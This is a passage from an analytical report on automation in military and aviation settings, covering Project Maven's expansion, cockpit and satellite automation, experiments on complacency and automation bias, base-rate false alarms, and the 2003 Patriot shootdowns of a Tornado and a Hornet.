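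Automation can also pass on information faster. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators about a tool that his staff had built during Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran in 2026. According to Military Times' *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026), the tool converts top-secret intelligence to a lower classification and sends it to cockpits in two to three seconds, a job that had taken people 20 to 30 minutes. Conley said his command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft. Outsiders cannot check this because the article gives none of the data, though getting intelligence 20 minutes sooner would plainly matter to a crew flying towards a missile battery.

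Armed forces also automate because their opponents may be faster. Pamela Melroy, formerly of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, argued in 2017 that adversaries had learned to act faster than the United States could decide how to respond. This reason would apply even without overload, because a staff with time to spare would still want to decide before the enemy did.

The decision that led to Maven shows that an organisation may give other solutions little weight once it has framed its problem. In 2016 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of procurement, watched video from small drones in Baghdad, asked who was analysing it and learned that nobody was. The Pentagon set up an Automation Working Group that October. After two months the group recommended commercial artificial intelligence, and Shultz and Clarke write that it rejected all other options as "non-starters". But they also describe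 its task as examining the options for *automating* the analysis, so it could hardly have recommended fewer cameras or a better screen. The recommendation strongly suggests that the Pentagon wanted automation, but gives little reason to think that automation beat the alternatives in a fair comparison.

### What the operator hands over

The earliest stages of a task are often the easiest to automate, and this has worked well in airliner cockpits. On the Boeing 727 and the first 747s, a flight engineer sat at a side panel and watched the engines, fuel, electrical supply, hydraulics and cabin pressure. On the Boeing 757 and 767, which entered service in the early 1980s, computers monitored most of these readings and displayed a message when one left its normal range. Computers also took over some of the adjustments. *Automation Integration* (Barnett and Meliza, 2003) gives the example of the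 B-1B bomber, in which a computer moves fuel between tanks as the engines burn it, to keep the aircraft balanced.

A U.S. presidential task force concluded in 1981 that the new airliners did not need a third crew member to fly safely. The flight engineer's post then disappeared from new designs, and the two pilots took on whatever work the computers did not do. The computers filter readings such as oil pressure well because engineers know the safe range in advance.

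Filters also differ in what they leave visible. The National Research Council distinguishes filters that highlight the relevant aircraft and grey out the rest from filters that remove the rest from the screen. A controller can notice an aircraft that was greyed out by mistake, but not one that was removed.

Cueing goes a step further by flagging items for a person to examine. Satellite operators rely on it to avoid collisions. Ground radars track satellites and debris, and computers predict which pairs will pass close together. Because the predicted positions are uncertain, software calculates a probability of collision instead of relying on the predicted distance alone. Many operators consider a manoeuvre when the probability exceeds about 1 in 10,000. For the few alerts that remain, an analyst checks newer tracking data, decides whether to move the satellite and, if needed, plans a manoeuvre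 that will not create another close approach.

A system that recommends actions also takes over part of the choice. In the Maven Smart System, a software platform that grew out of Project Maven, a user can select a possible target detected by software and see a ranked list of aircraft or weapons that could strike it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes comparisons of these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike in the same program. The choice of weapon is roughly level 3 on the ten-level scale, but the earlier stages, in which software finds and labels the target, are much more automated.

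Air-defence systems can take the last step too. The American Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must order each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode raises the level of automation from 5 to 6. This saves the seconds that the officer in the example did not have, but it also removes a check on mistaken identification. That check matters because the Patriot system shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

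SpaceX has automated the whole sequence for its Starlink satellites. They receive predictions of close approaches from the ground and plan and carry out their own manoeuvres. Coordination with other operators has been harder to automate. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite out of the way of a Starlink satellite after the estimated risk of collision rose to about 1 in 1,000. The two organisations had exchanged emails when the risk was lower, but SpaceX said a fault in its on-call paging system kept its operator from seeing later messages. Two satellites that each avoid collisions automatically could move into each other's path, so their owners have to agree on who moves.

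### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

Maven began in the spring of 2017 with the narrow purpose of finding and classifying objects in drone video for the campaign against Islamic State. Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps, who led it, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. But another participant recalls in the Modern War Institute's *Teaching technology innovation and modern war at Stanford part 4* that the team wanted "a 100X solution".

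The first algorithms fell well short of both goals. They drew boxes around vehicles, buildings and people, but Shultz and Clarke report that only about half of the detections were accurate and that the software had difficulty telling men, women and children apart. An analyst had to check every box. Special operations teams criticised the software's performance but thought the idea was promising. Maven's engineers went to the teams' bases to revise the software with them.

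Preparing the software also took a lot of manual work. The military's video sat in separate archives that could not exchange data, so the team posted hard drives to units around the world, with fifty or more in circulation at any time. People copied the footage, selected useful parts, labelled the objects in it and copied it again for the developers.

Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The project then moved beyond video. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers practised the whole process of finding, approving and firing at targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using the system performed as well as an American targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003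 Iraq war.

This figure has become the best-known claim about Maven's effect on staffing. Probasco's team interviewed unnamed corps members, officials and contractors, and observed one development exercise. The figure compares an exercise with a war, in which the enemy hides and the data are worse, so it shows a large saving under favourable conditions but does not establish that one soldier can replace a hundred. Probasco also reports that army leaders hoped to reach a thousand targeting decisions an hour. Divided equally among 20 people, that rate would give each person 72 seconds per decision.

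The Maven Smart System spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five regional and functional commands. According to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a "program of record", which gives it a permanent place in the budget (*Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026, a Reuters story on Newsmax). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

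By then the system combined satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Cukor said in 2026 that analysts had once spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. His figures were loose, but if they were roughly right, the largest saving of time may have come from putting the data in one place, which has little to do with recognising objects. Woods and colleagues would attribute much of that saving to better organisation of the data.

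American officials and CSIS have credited the system with helping forces strike large numbers of targets in Iran.

| Period in 2026 | Targets | Who makes the claim | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | CSIS, without naming a source for the number | 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | More than 2,000 | Defence officials, as Terrill reports | 500 |
| 38 days | 13,000 | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as Harper reports | 342 |

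The figures are consistent with one another if the pace fell after the first day. They are weaker evidence of Maven's effect, because the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and the targets that planners had prepared before the war. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what had been possible before the system, but gives no earlier figure. A count of targets also does not show how many were the right ones. On the first day, a missile hit a school in Minab, killing at least 168 people by the UN and Iranian count cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

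### Where the spare capacity goes

Faster work does not necessarily leave the operator with less to do. In safety research, the "law of stretched systems" holds that organisations run their systems close to capacity and use any improvement to work faster or do more. David Woods credits the law to the organisational psychologist Larry Hirschhorn.

In the earlier queueing example, the analyst handled 20 reports an hour at 2.5 minutes each. Suppose software halves the handling time, and the organisation then decides how many reports to send.

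| Situation | Reports per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 20 | 83% | 15 minutes |
| With software, same load | 20 | 42% | 2 minutes |
| With software, double load | 40 | 83% | 7.5 minutes |
| With software, same delay as before | 44 | 92% | 15 minutes |

If the load stays the same, the software relieves the analyst. If the load doubles, the analyst is as busy as before, although customers receive each report in half the time. If customers will tolerate the old delay, the organisation can send 44 reports an hour, which makes the analyst busier than before.

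Maven's growth fits this pattern. CSIS reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and that, according to people in the industry, the number has since risen considerably. Once a system can combine sources automatically, adding another takes little extra work. Officials told Terrill's publication that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading them would occupy 25,000 people for eight hours. The Pentagon would never have employed that many people to read those pages, so the system has not saved that labour. It has produced new output, some of which people must now read.

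Automation also creates new tasks. During the Iran war, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, placed data scientists beside its operations staff. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports an official's account of what they built. If the official's figures are right, one tool summarizes the previous day in about 15 seconds, compared with four to five hours of staff time. Other tools forecast munitions use or pick out diplomatic cables about access to bases, and someone may need to act on their warnings.

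In Iraq, better intelligence helped Task Force 714 carry out more raids, which produced more phones and documents to analyse.

The "law" describes a common choice, and organisations can choose otherwise. When cockpit automation reduced the crew's work, airlines used much of the freed capacity to fly with two people instead of three. SpaceX has used its freed capacity to improve safety. Its satellites move at collision risks well below the 1 in 10,000 threshold that many operators use, which means more manoeuvres but little extra work for staff. Where a person still handles every item, whoever controls the flow of work decides whether that person gets any relief.

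### The work that automation adds

Automation also creates new tasks. Barnett and Meliza, psychologists at the US Army Research Institute, compared pilots' concerns about cockpit automation with soldiers' experience of networked computers in vehicles and command posts. They started with 114 problems that other researchers had collected from aviation and set aside 11 that applied only to aircraft or that they could not classify. They found 64 of the remaining 103 in army units.

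Attention was a common problem. The aviation collection contained 174 citations for the concern that automation may demand attention. Under army doctrine, vehicle commanders were supposed to keep their heads out of the hatch much of the time, but the new screens drew their eyes inside. Soldiers could set alerts instead of watching constantly, but many did not use them. They also had to choose filters that controlled how the display showed the battlefield and keep the right overlays loaded. They had to check the network connection too, because a vehicle's computer could run normally while receiving no new data.

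Frequent software changes led to incompatible versions and more training. Only one citation in the aviation collection concerned multiple versions, but they were a major problem for the army. Barnett and Meliza matched the two fields' concerns by judgement, and the 62 percent overlap measures how many types of concern the fields share, not how much time each takes. Still, the overlap suggests that the extra work comes from automation in general and not just from poorly designed cockpits.

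The same needs have appeared with Maven. In the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, training lead Mike Clowser said that units were receiving the system so fast that instructors had to catch up. The army was developing an eight-hour course for operators. Eight hours is modest if the software saves several hours a day, but users will need more training as its functions change.

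### Clumsy automation

The timing of the extra work can matter more than the amount. Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews for NASA in the 1980s, used the term "clumsy automation" for systems that reduce work when the operator has little to do and add it when the operator is busy.

The flight management computer is a classic example of automation that gives only partial relief. In cruise, it follows the planned route for hours, and the pilots have little to do except monitor it. Then, during the descent, a controller assigns a different runway. In an older aircraft, the crew would tune the radio aid for the new runway, set the course and turn. With the computer, one pilot has to find the new approach in a menu, enter it, check that the route joins up correctly and confirm any height and speed restrictions. That pilot is looking down at a keypad just when both should be watching for other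 aircraft and preparing to land. Crews can avoid this if they decide early enough to fly manually or switch to simpler automation, such as an autopilot that holds a selected heading.

Experiments show that automation tends to reduce workload in routine use. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and found that a higher degree of automation improved performance while the automation worked properly, with a similar but weaker benefit for workload. The two-person airliner crew is practical evidence of this reduction, since two pilots could not safely have added a flight engineer's whole job to their own.

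These findings are compatible with Wiener's, because an average can fall while the peak rises. Suppose tasks occupy a crew for 50 percent of a 90-minute cruise and 80 percent of a 30-minute descent, and a new computer changes these figures to 20 and 95 percent. Average utilisation over the two hours falls from about 58 to 39 percent, but the crew's spare time during the descent shrinks from six minutes to a minute and a half.

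## How people miss the failures of automation they monitor

As Bainbridge observed, automation usually leaves someone with the job of noticing when it fails. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) argues for keeping air traffic controllers in this role because engineers are unlikely ever to build a complex system that never fails, and automation is particularly poor at detecting its own failures. People also miss many of these failures, and psychologists have been studying why since the 1940s.

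### The decline of vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts late in a watch. Norman Mackworth, whose results Bainbridge later used, studied the problem with a clock face whose pointer moved one step a second and occasionally jumped two. Participants watched it for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. After half an hour they detected 10 to 15 percent fewer double jumps than at the start, and their detection rate then declined more slowly. Researchers have since found similar declines in people who monitor semi-automated trains, industrial processes and computer networks under attack.

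Some of the decline occurs because people become less willing to report signals. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, distinguishes between an observer's ability to tell a signal from noise and the amount of evidence the observer wants before reporting one. People who have seen no signals for twenty minutes come to expect none, so they want more evidence and miss more faint signals. Fatigue also weakens attention. In 2008 Joel Warm and colleagues argued that watching for rare events is hard and stressful mental work, which would explain why operators can feel exhausted after a shift in which almost nothing happened.

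Unlike Mackworth's participants, who had a single task and no help from a machine, most operators of automated systems have several tasks and a machine that detects most events for them. Both differences give operators further reasons to miss events.

### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means giving less attention to checking an automated system than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means basing a decision on the system's output instead of one's own search and judgement. Suppose that software flags aircraft that leave their planned routes. A controller who knows that the software misses some deviations but stops looking at the routes anyway is complacent. A controller who sees a flag and orders the aircraft to turn without comparing its track with the flight plan shows automation bias.

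Psychologists also distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission. In an error of omission, the automation gives no warning and the operator misses the event. In an error of commission, the automation gives a wrong warning or instruction and the operator follows it without checking, or despite evidence against it. Complacency leads mostly to omissions. Automation bias can lead to both, because an operator may treat the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong. In their review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey therefore proposed a single model of complacency and bias, based on attention.

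*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In the experiment, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

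After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. Some of the constant routines had low reliability, so steady performance seems to have led people to stop checking even without a good record.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they noticed failures very efficiently over sessions of about half an hour, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This qualifies Bainbridge's view that people cannot monitor effectively for longer than that. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and that practice alone does not overcome it. This is a problem for organisations because they often automate a task so that the operator can do something else at the same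 time.

### What an aid gains and what it costs

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people with an automated aid miss events they would have noticed without it. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the detailed results. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and displayed instructions. The eight trials included 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

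| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one of them followed no wrong instructions.

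Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, giving about 11 more correct responses where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. In their abstract, Skitka and colleagues stress that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events on which it failed. On average, each failure lost about four times as many correct responses as each correct announcement gained. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about 20 percent of events. This calculation counts every event equally, but in a real aircraft one missed engine fire could outweigh years of slightly more accurate routine responses.

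On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, so overestimating the aid does not explain why they relied on it. But people can know that a machine is imperfect and still leave it to watch the gauges. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

### Experts and two-person crews

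Professionals make the same errors. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Attempts to make some pilots feel accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable made them careful.

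Pilots in the study also tended to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An honest crew may therefore tell investigators that several instruments confirmed a warning when only the warning had appeared. Pilots' predictions of their own behaviour are not much more reliable. In one simulator study, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

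Air traffic controllers showed a similar weakness in a 2005 experiment by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman. Experienced controllers used an aid that identified possible conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the aid missed a conflict near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the aid. Experience gives some protection. In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying noticed more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency.

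Skitka tested whether adding a second person reduces errors, using 144 students in crews, half of which were individuals and half pairs. Pairs did no better than individuals at catching unannounced events, and they followed just as many wrong instructions. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six events, or 31 percent. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. One possible reason the pairs did no better is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the work. The test was also fairly hard for the pairs, because the student acting as co-pilot had to solve multiplication problems while watching the screen.

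Skitka tried several ways of making the students more careful. Neither an order to verify the aid's instructions nor the word "Verify" beside each one significantly reduced errors. Explaining errors of omission and commission beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not help them notice events that the aid had missed. An instruction can remind a warned operator to check it, but no instruction appears when the aid misses an event, so the operator has to remember to check without a prompt.

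### False alarms and the base rate

Operators can also trust automation too little, usually because of false alarms. Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare.

Suppose that a surveillance system examines 100,000 objects, and that 1 in 1,000 is a threat. This proportion is the base rate. The system has a hit rate of 95 percent, meaning that it raises an alarm for 95 percent of threats, and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, meaning that it also raises one for 2 percent of harmless objects. The 100 threats produce 95 alarms. The 99,900 harmless objects produce 1,998. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5 percent, are true. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

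probability of a threat, given an alarm = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) = 0.045

The same detector performs very differently as the base rate changes.

| Threats among the objects | Share of alarms that are true | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 211 |

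Engineers who test the system on equal numbers of threats and harmless objects will therefore see almost no false alarms, while almost all the alarms its users get may be false. Better detection hardly helps, because even if the system caught every threat, only 4.8 percent of alarms would be true at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.1 percent would make about half of the alarms true. But the simplest way to cut that rate is to require stronger evidence before the alarm sounds, which makes the system miss more threats.

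In their 1997 article *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Victor Riley say that designers often set this trade-off without considering the base rate, and that the resulting false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automation or stop using it. Parasuraman and Peter Hancock applied Bayes' rule to the design of warning systems in a paper for *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, a 1998 conference collection edited by Scerbo and Mouloua.

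Experience with the system in the example would teach an operator to ignore it, because most of its alarms are false. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, finding one real threat takes nearly two hours. In 1995 the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues found that most people respond to alarms about as often as they believe the alarms are true. Someone who investigated a random 4.5 percent of the alarms in the example would find only about 4 percent of the threats, even though the system had detected 95 percent.

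It is acceptable for most alarms to be false if responding to them does little harm. Satellite operators who move a satellite when the probability of a collision reaches 1 in 10,000 expect almost every manoeuvre to prove unnecessary. They accept this because using a little fuel is much less serious than losing a satellite. An officer can't respond as readily to an alarm about a possible hostile aircraft, because a wrong response could kill the people on board.

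The officer needs a second source of evidence. If a second check has the same 95 percent hit rate and 2 percent false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first system's, an object that both flag has a 69 percent chance of being a threat. Automation bias removes much of this gain when the second check is a person. Their errors are not independent, because someone who already believes the alarm is likely to repeat the machine's mistake.

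The absence of an alarm, by contrast, is strong evidence in this example. An unflagged object has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a threat. Operators therefore have good reason to ignore unflagged objects, even though these include five of every 100 threats.

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion when people prefer their own judgement to a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes as an example, on the grounds that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Fogarty's inquiry does not quite support that account. The crew overlooked correct data from Aegis, but there is little sign that they distrusted the system.

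### Experiments with AI advice

Modern AI systems advise on questions whose answers operators cannot check against a gauge. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024) tested reliance on such advice in a national-security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

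People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. If they are right, a short introduction to an AI system could make some users rely on it too much.

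In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at matching their trust to the quality of the advice. Their training may explain this, since West Point teaches them about AI and military decisions. The academy may also select careful people, or the 45 percent of invited cadets who took part may have been more interested than the rest. The cadets were also answering a survey of about 12 minutes, with no lives at stake and no other work to do. Parasuraman's experiments suggest that people are less likely to over-rely on automation in such conditions than in a busy command post.

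In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the University of Pennsylvania tested more directly how people respond to wrong AI answers. They call adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender." Their participants answered seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer that a little thought would expose. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer on others.

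The first study tested 359 people. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8 percent of questions correctly. Those with access answered 71.0 percent correctly when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the questions and followed 79.8 percent of the wrong answers they received. Those with access were also more confident than those without, with scores of 77 and 65 on a 100-point scale.

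The 79.8 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. The drop in accuracy, from 45.8 percent without AI to 31.5 percent when the chatbot gave a wrong answer, is a better measure of the harm. As in Skitka's experiment, the aid created new errors but raised accuracy overall, to about 51 percent if its right and wrong answers were equally common.

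A further study gave some people only 30 seconds for each question. Another paid some people for correct answers and told them after each question whether they were right.

| Condition | Wrong AI answers that people followed after consulting it |
|---|---|
| First study | 79.8% |
| Second study, no time limit | 74.6% |
| Second study, 30-second limit | 72.3% |
| Third study, no payment or feedback | 80.0% |
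| Third study, payment and feedback | 57.7% |

Time pressure thus did not make people follow wrong answers more often. Yet Gupta (2026) writes in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article that discusses the strike on Minab, that the time limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI. That figure comes from Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of all three studies. They compared following a wrong answer with rejecting it and then answering correctly, and left out people who rejected it but still got the question wrong. The odds ratio was 3.19 (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88), so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

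The pooled results also suggest that the time limit mainly stopped people from working out a better answer. The share of cases in which people rejected a wrong answer and found the right one fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6 percent, while the share in which they rejected it but still answered wrongly rose by about 8 points. That would still matter to an officer with about a minute to review a target, who might doubt the software's label but not have time to identify the object.

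Payment and feedback helped considerably, but participants still followed most of the wrong answers they received. The feedback told them within seconds whether each answer was correct, and intelligence analysts rarely get feedback like that.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a related experiment from 2026. The researchers chose a model that was usually wrong, so that relying on it could not count as sensible use of a good tool. People without AI answered 27 percent of questions correctly, while people with it answered 9 percent correctly. Willingness to admit ignorance fell from 44 to 3 percent. But the participants may have had a sensible reason to trust the model if other chatbots had usually given them good answers. In that case, the experiment measures the harm from trusting a bad model more than it measures carelessness.

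### The dispute over complacency

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that complacency is a "folk model", a familiar label that only appears to explain an error. Investigators find that a crew missed a failure and conclude that the crew was complacent, but their only evidence of complacency is the missed failure. The reasoning is circular, and no evidence could disprove it. The definition of complacency in NASA's incident-reporting system, "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance, is open to the same objection because an investigator cannot observe self-satisfaction in a flight recording.

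Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected in 2003 that missing a failure does not prove that an operator checked too little. Operators have other work, and they usually find nothing wrong when they check a reliable system. Researchers can call an operator complacent only if they know how often an ideal operator would have checked, and even an ideal operator would miss some failures.

A simple model illustrates Moray's point. Suppose that each check takes five seconds of attention, and that each second of an undetected fault does as much harm as losing 100 seconds of attention to other work. If the operator checks every T seconds, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average. The cost per second is then:

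cost = 5/T + (100 × T/2) / (mean seconds between faults)

The best interval between checks is one minute if a fault occurs once in 10 hours, and ten minutes if it occurs once in 1,000 hours. An operator who checks every ten minutes will miss four out of five faults that last two minutes, but is not complacent by Moray's standard. The same reasoning applies to AI advice. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), deferring to AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

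In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of trust in automation, situation awareness and mental workload against criticism from Dekker and Hollnagel. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signs and people's own ratings, separately from task performance. For example, a researcher can record how often an operator looks at a gauge before any failure occurs. Researchers can then test predictions about trust and find them wrong, which would be impossible if the explanation were circular.

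The charge of circularity largely fails against these experiments, because the researchers did not have to infer a state of mind from a single mistake. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh varied the automation and measured how well people detected its failures. Skitka and colleagues compared people with and without an aid on the same events.

Moray's objection is harder to dismiss, because neither experiment included a calculation of how often participants should have checked. Skitka's students also scored better overall with the aid, so relying on it may have been reasonable. However, if they had looked at the gauges less to concentrate on tracking the target, their tracking should have improved, and it did not improve significantly. They also followed wrong instructions that they could have caught by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate. Parasuraman's participants missed failures even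 when the automation was consistently unreliable and frequent checking would have been worthwhile. People sensibly limiting their attention probably explains some missed failures, but not all of those in these experiments.

Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is still strong when applied to accident reports. To show that a crew was complacent, an investigator needs to know how often the crew checked the automation and how often checking was worthwhile, given how reliable the automation was. A cockpit recording may show which buttons the pilots pressed and what they said, but it seldom shows where they were looking.

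## Over-reliance in air defence and targeting

Military investigators can usually establish what an automated system displayed, what else the operators could have consulted and how long they had, even when they cannot tell how often the operators checked the system. These facts help distinguish automation bias from cases in which the system worked as designed but used an incorrect record and passed the error on faster than people would have.

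### A British Tornado, March 2003

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that had just begun its descent to an air base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry, which drew on the aircraft's data recorder and on British and American witnesses.

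The Patriot battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missiles. Its crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, flying straight at them. The battery queried the track electronically and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as the rules allowed them to do in self-defence against such a missile.

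The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. Engineers had based them on the many types available around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them as the aircraft began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq, which would have made them much narrower.

The Tornado did not reply because its identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder had failed, probably from a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning. Ground crew had tested the transponder successfully before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The air defence battery could query the encrypted mode, but it had not loaded the codes for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.

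The IFF check got no reply, which seemed to confirm the symbol but gave the crew little new evidence, because the software already treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

The crew could not easily get better evidence in a minute. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link to show them the other aircraft in the area. They could have checked the symbol by waiting, since the inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the symbol had been right, waiting would have risked letting the missile hit their own radar. The Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their exercises had not concentrated on recognising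 false alarms.

The RAF inquiry named eight contributory factors. Five concerned the Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The others were the Tornado's faulty transponder, route and airspace planning, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no single cause.

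US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower account. It attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry also did not find that the crew had broken the rules, but it held that the rules themselves had contributed.

### A US Navy Hornet, April 2003

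After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The software could then stay in automatic mode without firing, because nothing could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, believes commanders wanted a chance to look again before each engagement.

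On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets were returning to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq when a Patriot missile hit one of them, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which entered the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also reported a missile, which it judged to be heading towards itself and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, and the command centre ordered two launches.

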